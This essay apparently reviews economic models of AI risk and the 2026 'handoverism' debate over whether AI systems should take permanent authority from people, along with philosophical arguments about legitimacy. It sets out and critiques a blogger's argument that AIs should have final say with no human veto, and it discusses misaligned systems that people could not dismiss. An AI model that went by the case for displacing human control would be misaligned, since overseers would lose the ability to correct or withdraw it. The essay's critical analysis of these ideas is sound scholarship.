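They also assume that governments choose the best safety policy, and they warn that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. One critic in an online discussion of the argument, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries, however rich, may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. This seems to me a serious problem for applying the model to AI, since rivalry is one of the main reasons governments and companies give for moving quickly.

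Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster progress would make people both richer and safer. Their conclusion is about progress in general, so people could still speed up some technologies and hold back others. They also say their argument gives no reason to leave risky technologies unregulated. In their model, regulation is one of the main ways wealth reduces risk.

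### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Some evidence suggests that rich countries spend more on safety as their economies grow. Health has taken a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with US health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites both trends, but asks whether faster science would do more harm than good despite them if it helped terrorists engineer deadly viruses. Clancy wrote the report as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds scientific research and work on catastrophic risks.

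Clancy first estimates what science is worth without the new dangers. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because science raises incomes and improves health for a long time. He then supposes that the yearly risk of engineered pandemics will soon jump as science advances. If these pandemics could not end civilization, faster science would still be worthwhile as long as they raised the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. With today's population, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year.

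Clancy takes estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists. They debated the risks in groups, often for dozens of hours, and could change their answers. In the final estimates, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10%.

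Clancy finds that neither group forecasts enough deaths to outweigh the benefits of science, but the risk of extinction makes the answer uncertain. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. On the specialists' figures, in one version of the model, the risks of faster science outweigh its benefits for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, only someone who valued the distant future enormously would want to slow science down.

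He leaves out the dangers of AI itself, because companies drive most of its progress and he is interested in academic science. But if AI will soon provide good defences against engineered viruses, speeding up biology now could bring the weapons before the defences. In that case, a delay of a few years might prevent the attacks altogether instead of just postponing them.

### Guesses about the risk

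One objection to all these models is that nobody knows the probabilities. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of p(doom) ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk). They describe their own values for the four probabilities as illustrations.

Jones replies that he aims to show what the answer depends on, not to provide one. His second model also doesn't require an estimate of the risk. He uses it to calculate the highest risk worth taking, which readers can compare with their own estimates. Growiec and Prettner do the same.

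This is a good reply, and it works even for people who are very unsure of the risk. Someone who thinks a 1% risk and a 20% risk are equally likely should put the overall chance of extinction at 10.5%. That is well above 4.9%, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model for 10% growth at risk aversion of 2. But that limit is partly a guess too. It depends on how much a year of life is worth and whether AI would make people live longer, and a change in either can make it several times higher.

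The simple choice between using AI and not using it also leaves out the option of waiting, which Bostrom examines in his timing model. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best. A summary and extension of his paper for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma'*, tests such pauses. According to a correction from August 2025, waiting is the best choice under some of the summary's assumptions.

### One planner for eight billion people

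The planner in these models makes one choice for everyone, although people have good reasons to choose differently. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption, so they may accept risks that rich people would refuse. In his first model, with a yearly risk of 1% and risk aversion of 2, Americans who consume half the national average would want to use the AI for about 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction. Those who consume twice the average would want to switch it off immediately. A choice based on the average of these preferences would suit neither group, and neither could opt out.

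The poor would also need to receive their share of the growth. Jones's planner gives everyone the same percentage increase, but a poor person has little reason to risk death for growth that goes mostly to the owners of AI companies.

Adding up individual choices may also understate how bad people think extinction is. To Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner add an argument from evolution. If some members of a population die, the survivors can have children and the population can recover, but it can't recover if everyone dies. People may therefore be right to take risks with their own lives that humanity as a whole should not take.

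Häggström's objection about consent applies to the planner too, and so does Bostrom's reply that an analysis need not settle who should choose. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the real decision. They think these people may be unusually willing to take risks and may feel that competition leaves them no choice. The decision could therefore be much worse than the planner's.

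### The control that the models assume

Like Bostrom's papers, these models give control no value of its own. In Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, which they call "cornucopia", an aligned AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Their planner always prefers this to a world where people remain in charge and grow rich more slowly. Growiec and Prettner do worry that a loss of agency and purpose could eventually threaten human survival, but in their model losing control reduces welfare only if people die from it.

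A modeller could easily add a term for control, as in the example of the button. Choosing the size of that term is harder, and it depends on whether self-government is good apart from its results.

Even without such a term, the models' results depend on people being in control. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, wealth makes the world safer only because people can decide to spend it on safety. If growth also weakened their power to make that decision, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts, a richer world might not be safer.

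Jones's first model depends on control even more directly, because people must be able to switch off an AI that is making them 10% richer every year. With a yearly risk of 1% and risk aversion of 2, they should switch it off after four and a half years. If they took more than about ten years, they would have been better off never turning it on.

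## Should authority pass to AI systems that decide better than people?

Growiec and Prettner's planner lets an aligned AI make the important decisions because the economy then grows faster. Others would hand over such decisions for moral reasons. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions instead of humans. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

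The essay argues that people should hand authority over to AIs, and that those AIs should reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they meet a good argument. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other. Bentham's Bulldog is very worried about AIs that would lock in the moral beliefs of today's humans forever or run the world for profit.

Authority could pass to AI systems in several ways. AIs might gradually take on more decisions because they decide better than people. Rival groups, each sure that its own morality is correct, might agree to let AIs decide because each expects the AIs to take its side. Governments might give votes to digital minds, which could come to outnumber people. In any of these cases, Bentham's Bulldog expects that people would at some point have to take a deliberate step, such as giving AIs control of the legal system.

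### Why AI might govern better

The first argument for passing authority to AI systems is that they could in principle be far more compassionate and honest than any person. Evolution shaped human character without regard for morality, but developers can aim for morality directly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. Anthropic's model Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

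The next two premises are about competence and speed. People will have to decide how to share the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and how to stop small groups from using future technology to threaten whole civilizations. A superintelligence would probably understand these problems better than any government. Some threats might also develop faster than people can respond.

The last premise is that human rule would miss most of the value the future could hold. Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In an optimal world, AIs discover the correct moral values and act on them. In a compromise world, there are no correct values, so AIs find an arrangement that does well by all reasonable values. In an unguided world, which human rule would probably produce, nobody optimises for any particular moral values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less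 than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise. Based on these guesses, human rule would achieve less than 1% of the possible value.

The guess is so low because moral theories can disagree enormously about what to do with a galaxy. Totalism ranks worlds by their total welfare. On critical-level theories, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a threshold. If the most efficient way to raise total welfare is to create huge numbers of barely happy people, a critical-level theory could rank a totalist's ideal world below an empty one. People rarely study such questions, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts they would listen if an AI told them the answers. Most people have never considered the suffering of wild animals, for example, even though nearly all sentient creatures are wild animals.

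### How strong are the premises?

The evidence that AI systems are virtuous comes mostly from conversation, where a virtuous model and a merely polite one behave much the same. A president's character also has to withstand bribes, fear and ambition, and no chatbot has been tested with comparable power.

The premise about competence is the strongest of the four, at least for questions of fact. Speed matters too, but a system can respond quickly without having final authority. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices crash, under rules that people wrote in advance and can rewrite. Bentham's Bulldog considers decisions about distant galaxies the most valuable, but they are among the least urgent, since nobody will reach those galaxies for a very long time. People would need to hurry only if they were about to settle such questions permanently by accident.

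Human moral history supports both sides. Almost every past society did things that now seem appalling, and ours probably does too. But people also ended legal slavery and gave women the vote, largely because those who objected could argue and organise against those in power. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that human decisions have improved and doubts only that they will improve fast enough.

The 1% figure implies that a handover could be better than human rule even if it would almost certainly fail. Suppose an optimal world is worth 100 units, human rule is worth 1, and a failed handover is worth nothing. A handover with a 2% chance of success would be worth 2 units on average, twice as much as human rule, despite a 98% chance of destroying everything. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend this gamble. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* points out that a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the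 future's value, so the enormous stakes are also a good reason to refuse the gamble and be patient.

The figure also depends on a moral theory. If value keeps rising with the number of happy minds, a civilization that leaves most galaxies empty wastes nearly all the value it could have created. But human rule might waste very little if a secure, free and prosperous civilization already has most of what matters. The AIs are supposed to work out which theory is right, so nobody can know before a handover how much value it would add.

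### The six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only when all of these conditions hold:

- Alignment. There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either because they behave well when they could get away with behaving badly or because researchers can read their motives from their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude. The AIs really want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds when the evidence changes.
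- No lock-in. They remain willing to revise their values, unless they have strong reason to think they have found the right ones.
- Coherence. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence. They are vastly more capable than people before they take over most decisions.
- Testing. They have a good record on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making high-stakes decisions with their advice.

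These conditions are demanding, and Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that today's systems fail at least the one about coherence. The essay is about whether to hand over authority, not when, though it expresses some worry about short-term measures that would make a handover less likely ever to happen.

The conditions also depend on one another. The AIs should change their values for good reasons and otherwise keep them stable, so whoever checks the AIs must be able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

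### Can people recognise better moral judgment?

Ethics, like economic policy, has no final score like the one that decides a game of Go. It also has no equivalent of the computer programs that can check a mathematical proof line by line, even one no human could have found. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing benchmarks for philosophy.

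Philosophers could judge whether an AI states arguments fairly, notices contradictions and anticipates objections, but they would have more trouble judging its conclusions. Suppose an AI decides that humanity should redesign wild ecosystems to spare animals pain. Philosophers who already worry about wild animals might call this an insight, while others might call it a sign that the AI's training had gone wrong. Such cases are bound to come up, because a suitable AI is supposed to hold some views that people reject.

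To tell whether an AI has found a moral truth or only an opinion it likes, Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking the AI, once there is some assurance of its philosophical ability. The proposal depends entirely on that assurance, which Bentham's Bulldog plans to discuss in later essays.

The same difficulty applies to an AI's motives. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo, a scientist and writer, finds it unclear how anyone could determine that it was aligned.

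People trust experts whose skills they lack. A patient who knows no surgery can choose a good surgeon, but only because other doctors, survival figures and the courts help to expose bad ones. An AI could earn moral trust in a similar way, by pointing out moral errors that people came to recognise after thinking about them. This would be evidence of good judgment, but only on views that people can learn to share. Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand authority to AI largely for the sake of views that people would keep rejecting.

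Another suggestion is to act only when several AIs agree, such as the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bentham's Bulldog intends this mainly to stop any one company from promoting its own values, and it would help with that. It would help less with mistakes that the models share. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong at once only 0.1% of the time. But the companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If half of each model's errors come from a flaw that all three share, all three are wrong at once at least 5% of the time.

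### Does a good record on small decisions carry over?

Even a long record of success does not rule out rare disasters. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the next 1,000 decisions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A company can usually recover from such a mistake, but a civilization may not if the mistake is irreversible.

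This calculation also depends on the later decisions resembling the earlier ones. An AI that runs a company has customers who can leave, courts that can fine it and a board that can replace it. If it behaves well only because of these restraints, people can learn little from its record about how it would behave without them, and they can't test that without removing the restraints. Bentham's Bulldog is right, in a footnote, that people in the far future will know whether superintelligence is aligned, because otherwise it will probably have killed them, but this doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand.

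As with AI systems, it is hard to know how human leaders will use power before they have it. No earlier job shows how someone will behave with command of a nuclear arsenal, and an election campaign is a poor test of character. Societies have dealt with this mostly by limiting what leaders can do and how long they can stay in office, so that a society doesn't have to choose its leaders perfectly. Permanently handing authority to AI systems would give up this protection when a bad choice would do the most harm.

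### From cars to governments

Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news outlet Axios, that people who favour turning decisions over to AI often use driving as an analogy. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Refusing to hand over control might even be unethical if AI could prevent disasters better than any person.

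There is a good argument for letting AI systems drive cars if they do it better than people. Everyone on the road wants to arrive without a crash, and engineers can count crashes per million miles. One bad decision rarely affects more than a few vehicles, and a regulator can take a faulty fleet off the road. Some government work, such as directing air traffic or spotting disease outbreaks, is similar.

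Other decisions have no agreed goal. Suppose a government has to close a gap in its pension fund by raising the retirement age, raising taxes or cutting pensions. An AI might predict accurately how many builders would die before reaching a higher retirement age, and how much a tax rise would cost young families. Its forecasts could settle many arguments about facts, but voters who accepted all of them could still disagree about whose loss mattered more.

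Bentham's Bulldog replies that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently good philosopher could find the right balance between builders and young families. If there are none, the AI could act as though moral theories had seats in a parliament, in proportion to the number of people who would hold each one after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, totalists get 50% of the seats, a person-affecting view gets 30% and critical-level theories get 20%.

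A parliament also needs voting rules. If it decides by simple majority, totalists with 50% of the seats fall just short of a majority, but with 51% they win every vote. If each theory instead gets resources in proportion to its seats, the extra percentage point hardly matters. Someone has to choose between these rules and estimate what billions of people would believe after ideal reflection. People disagree about these constitutional questions for the same reasons they disagree about pensions.

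### Advice, delegation and permanent authority

Even if AI decides better than people, it doesn't follow that it should have the final say. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it should, because a human veto would only make a wise superintelligence's decisions worse, just as an amateur's veto would only make the play of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, worse.

The comparison assumes that Carlsen is trying to win. An amateur with money on the game would want the veto if Carlsen might have secretly bet on the other side. Similarly, a human veto protects people if they have misjudged the AI.

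Whether the veto is worth keeping depends on how much value people would waste by misusing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned and would ruin the future, and people would notice and stop it half the time. The veto then saves 2.5% of the future's value on average. People should keep it unless their interference with a good AI would waste more than about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog expects human control to waste over 90%, so the disagreement about the veto comes down to how badly people would govern.

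People could give a better decision-maker at least three different roles:

| | Advice | Delegation that people can withdraw | Permanent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | People | AI, within limits that people set | AI |
| If people object | They ignore the advice | They overrule the AI or dismiss it | The decision stands |
| If the AI is misaligned | They may notice and stop listening | They may notice and remove it | They have no remedy |
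| Main cost | Good advice may go unused | People must stay able to do the job | A bad choice of AI is permanent |

If AI makes better decisions than people do, people clearly have a reason to ask its advice, and to delegate more to it as its record improves. The case for permanent authority also depends on assuming that people's power to take decisions back would always do more harm than good. Bentham's Bulldog argues for this partly by pointing out that people tend to accept the reforms they find least objectionable. The moral errors that remain are therefore the ones people least want to correct, and advice alone would not correct them. This is plausible, but it also means that a handover would make the most difference where people objected most strongly.

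Bentham's Bulldog also questions whether leaving people in charge is the cautious choice. People have locked in harmful institutions too, so starting with human rule and perhaps moving to AI is not obviously safer than doing the reverse. But human rule is easier to reverse, because people in charge can still decide to hand over authority later, while a misaligned superintelligence with final authority would have no reason to return it.

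The essay partly accepts this, recommending that an early handover be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If people could use that process in practice, they would have delegated power without giving up final authority. Representative democracy, which Bentham's Bulldog describes as a kind of handover, is also delegation, because voters can remove their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog and a cautious critic might therefore want much the same thing over the next few years, but they disagree about where it should lead. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people will probably drop out of most important decisions in the long run, whatever anyone prefers, because AI will be so much more capable.

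Another compromise in the essay would leave people in charge of the solar system while AIs decided what happened in the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about the Earth than about distant galaxies, so they might give up little they wanted. But the agreement would be hard to enforce if the AIs later changed their minds, because people would control only one solar system.

### When people can't take authority back

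A right to dismiss an AI system protects people only if they can afford to use that right. If a country lets AI run its power grid, hospitals and tax collection, taking the work back might cost 1% of national income in the first year, while the old staff are still around. Citizens would then dismiss the system over any policy that cost them more than that. Ten years later, when the staff have retired, taking the work back might cost 20%, and citizens would put up with almost anything that cost them less. Even with no change in the law, the system, or whoever controls it, could then ignore citizens' wishes far more freely.

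Citizens also have to notice that something is wrong. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore." If everyone who could audit the system has retired, citizens may know about its performance only from the system's own reports.

Finally, someone has to carry out the dismissal. If AI systems run the police and the courts, an order to step down works only if they obey it. An aligned system would obey, but people need the right to dismiss a system mainly in case it is not aligned.

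In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what must be true for AI's gain in power to cause people to lose theirs. With delegation, this kind of dependence would be enough, as it is in gradual disempowerment.

### The dispute of November 2026

By autumn 2026, people in Silicon Valley were calling this position "handoverism". In October, Dean Ball described a "silent consensus" among AI developers, and Teslo's essay appeared on November 11. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimated 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

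Executives began to distance themselves from the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI should remain under human control. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at the New York Times DealBook Summit in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he also said curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

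The Axios report followed on November 25. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also cited a company slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

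Mills listed several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he had said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

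Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds his point that people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, to keep their understanding and control of what matters.

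He also accused some AI chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

### Which disagreements are real?

Much of the argument was about words. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI, but none of them rejects delegating tasks to it, which their companies sell. "Some decision-making power" could describe either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), where he calls the Axios report's framing uncharitable and notes that anyone who lets Claude write software has already given it some decisions. The phrase "free will" added to the confusion, because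 people who lost every vote on how their country was run would still have free will.

Amodei's remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction if a regulator can withdraw the system, as with self-driving cars. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had also imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they judged it made sense to reward in people. That earlier idea is harder to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered it as one possibility and said that the AI's judgments could derive from human values. The Straits Times reports that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

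Observers disagree about how much Amodei's denial settles. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The denial and the Axios report could both be accurate, because Mills's sources described what some employees believe, which may differ from the chief executive's beliefs or the company's plans. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also disavowed the view that Ball describes.

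The companies had commercial reasons to take part in the dispute. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and "human control" is an attractive slogan for a rival. Mowshowitz thinks the Axios report's reference to "top AI executives" largely reflects a line that OpenAI often puts out.

Suleyman has a more substantial disagreement with Anthropic over how it trains Claude. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had said in September that this training could make AI impossible to control. Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good by the standards of a true ethics, if there is one, and Bentham's Bulldog praises this as good preparation for handing authority to AI. The company also trains Claude to accept human oversight, so its approach could suit either a handover or continued human control. The approach would become dangerous if Claude kept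 its values but stopped accepting oversight.

Amodei says there may need to be limits on AI that builds AI, and he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models fully autonomously, but he has not said where the limits should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each version speeds up work on the next. His complaint that rivals talk about control without changing their products therefore applies to some extent to Anthropic as well.

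In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) questions whether any of these companies can appeal to democracy, arguing that they are trying to replace people with machines and that nobody voted for this. Amodei could answer that voters don't approve most inventions in advance and can regulate them later, but that answer works only if AI leaves voters able to regulate it.

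Mowshowitz thinks the biggest problem is that the executives reject a handover without having a workable alternative. He thinks the arrangements people have suggested are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. One reason to take him seriously is that people can come to rely on AI systems so heavily that they can no longer use their right to withdraw authority from them. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligence, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all trying to build it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes using monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz says that this plan would need a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

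## Is self-government worth keeping if it gives worse results?

When Amodei denied wanting a handover, he compared the question to the old argument over autocracy. According to Castro, he thinks people should keep governing themselves even if a central authority could decide more efficiently. Philosophers have long disputed this, mostly with human rulers in mind.

A government is legitimate if it has the right, and not merely the power, to make decisions for people and enforce them. Suppose a stranger breaks into your bank account, invests your savings and doubles them. You are richer, but the stranger had no right to touch the money. The dispute is about whether a government that produces excellent results could also lack the right to govern.

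### Results, or a claim to a say

The American philosopher Richard Arneson thinks self-government would not be worth keeping if it gave worse results. He is an instrumentalist, meaning he judges forms of government entirely by their results. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argues that the right to vote differs from freedom of religion because it gives the voter power over other people. Voters help decide who pays more tax and who goes to prison. In his view, nobody has a right to that kind of power unless the arrangement protects everyone's basic rights better than the alternatives would. He supports democracy because he thinks it has done better than its rivals. If a superintelligence reliably governed with better results than democracy, an instrumentalist would have to favor rule by the superintelligence.

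Others think people have a claim to rule themselves that doesn't depend on ruling well. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano points out that people disagree about how to run the society they share, and that everyone is inclined to mistake their own interests for the common good. Under those conditions, he argues, a society can visibly treat its members as equals only by giving each an equal say. In "Rule Over None" (2014), Niko Kolodny argues instead that undemocratic rule makes some people the inferiors of others, and that equal votes help to prevent this.

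Both arguments work well against a king, or against a company that rules through its machines. They are weaker against a superintelligence that no person controls. Nobody would have any say, so its rule would not place anyone above their neighbours. Kolodny's complaint is about being inferior to other people, and it is unclear whether people can be inferior to an AI system in the same sense. A hurricane has enormous power over a town but is not its social superior. A system that issues orders that people are expected to obey seems more like a king than a hurricane, but someone who sees AI as very sophisticated equipment could disagree. An objection to rule by a benevolent superintelligence therefore needs to apply even if it treats everybody alike.

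### Mill and the good despot

In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues against a common saying of his day, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good. Mill first points out that the monarch would also have to be all-seeing and supervise every part of the administration in detail, which is more than any human could do. A superintelligence might be capable of that supervision.

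But Mill then grants the despot these powers and asks how everyone else would be affected. A man of "superhuman mental activity" would be running the affairs of a passive people. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a question when their conclusions will have no effect, so most people would stop thinking about public affairs. They would also care less about their country because they did nothing for it. Mill judges a government partly by how well it manages society's business and partly by what it does to people's minds and character, and good despotism fails the second test.

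An instrumentalist could accept all of this, because character is a result too. But then a superintelligence that cared about character could try to improve it, for example by letting towns run their own schools and encouraging public debate about its plans. Mill considers a despot who does something similar, and says that public opinion will sooner or later turn against him on some important matter. If the despot gives way, he has become a constitutional monarch, and if he doesn't, he has shown people that their debates change nothing. If a superintelligence gave way every time, people would have delegated decisions to it while keeping control.

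Some evidence suggests that taking part in public decisions changes people. In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), John Gastil and colleagues matched American court records with voting records and found that infrequent voters who had deliberated on criminal juries later voted more often. The effect is modest, and voting more often does not amount to having a better character.

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, also made an exception for peoples he considered unready for self-government. He thought despotism over them was legitimate if it prepared them to govern themselves. This should worry anyone who relies on him, because a superintelligence could regard all of humanity as not yet ready, and rulers easily believe this about their subjects.

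### Pettit and the kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose master is kind. The master never gives a cruel order and perhaps never interferes at all. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination. On his account, people are free only if nobody, however kind, has unchecked power over them.

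Under a benevolent superintelligence with permanent authority, people might live exactly as they liked, but only as long as the system allowed it.

Pettit accepts some interference. In a later book, *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes someone who drinks too much and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend may refuse to return the key tonight but doesn't dominate the drinker, who set the terms and can end them tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a country could let an AI system overrule its ministers on some questions without being dominated, if citizens could take the power back after a waiting period.

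Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit's theory describes unfreedom wrongly. They hold that people's freedom depends on which combinations of actions they will probably be able to perform. On this view, a typical slave is very unfree because masters usually interfere and slaves have to flatter them to prevent it. But if it were certain that a master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, the master's power would make little difference to the slave's freedom.

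The disagreement matters for AI because people would not need to flatter a system if they were certain of its goodwill. That would spare them much of what makes a kind master hard to live with. They would still be living by permission, and people differ on how bad that is in itself. In practice, though, nobody could be certain of the system's goodwill before giving it power, and any doubt gives Carter and Kramer, too, a reason to want a check on it.

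### Estlund on expertise

Bentham's Bulldog's main argument for a handover is that AI would make better decisions. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts that some people know much more than others about what governments should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. His reply to such an expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, your doctor may be right that you should give up salt, but that doesn't give them the right to force you to.

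Estlund requires that a justification for ruling people be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are. Even if one group has better judgment, others may reasonably suspect it of a bias that nobody has noticed yet. People would have the same suspicion about an AI system with surprising moral views, such as the view that wild ecosystems should be redesigned.

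Estlund's theory leaves more room for expertise than the slogan suggests. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but nobody wants to choose laws that way. He therefore thinks that fairness alone can't explain why people should obey democratic decisions, and that democracy must also make better decisions than chance would.

Estlund also describes an emergency in which a person gains authority without anyone's agreement. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses, but refusing is wrong, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority over him. A defender of handover could say that a superintelligence able to prevent a pandemic would be in the same position. If only the system could prevent it, people might well have a duty to follow its instructions. But the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends with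 it. Similarly, a pandemic would not give an AI system permanent power over schools and taxes.

### Danaher on opaque rule

In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher applied this debate to government in which algorithms collect the information and make or shape the decisions, which he calls "algocracy". Danaher thinks the legitimacy of a decision depends on whether people can take part in it and understand it, as well as on its results. Algorithms threaten participation and understanding because people may not know what data about them a system uses, and because the system may process information in ways no human can follow.

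Suppose an AI system decides to close the hospital in your town, and deaths fall across the country, as it predicted. It chose your hospital because of a pattern in forty thousand variables that no doctor or official can follow. You have the right to appeal, but you can't say what is wrong with the decision because you don't know the reason for it.

Human decisions can be opaque too. American juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and voters never have to explain themselves. But twelve ordinary citizens decide a jury's verdict, and anyone on trial could be a juror next year. This participation partly makes up for the lack of explanation, whereas rule by an opaque system would provide neither.

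Danaher doubts that people can solve the problem easily. If they resist such systems, they give up the better results, and governments will be under pressure to use the systems anyway. They could instead try to keep up, through human reviewers, simpler models or technology that improves human thinking, but he isn't confident that any of these would be enough. Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that life would look normal, with "clouds and trees and cats" still there, but no one would understand finance, politics or science any more.

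### A good life without control

The argument from recognition and struggle, which Klein takes from Fukuyama, concerns how people live more than who has the right to rule. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama argued that people want others to acknowledge their worth, and that some will look for something to fight about if all they have is comfort.

Klein's column includes an example of this. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts at once, and a new group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody in the profession had requested them. Fondacaro interprets the objection as a complaint about how OpenAI used its system, not about the system's intelligence, since the mathematicians had no part in the work. He adds that an institution that only made people feel heard would be manufacturing a sense of control, much as the rulers in Aldous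 Huxley's *Brave New World* manufacture contentment.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this intuition its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

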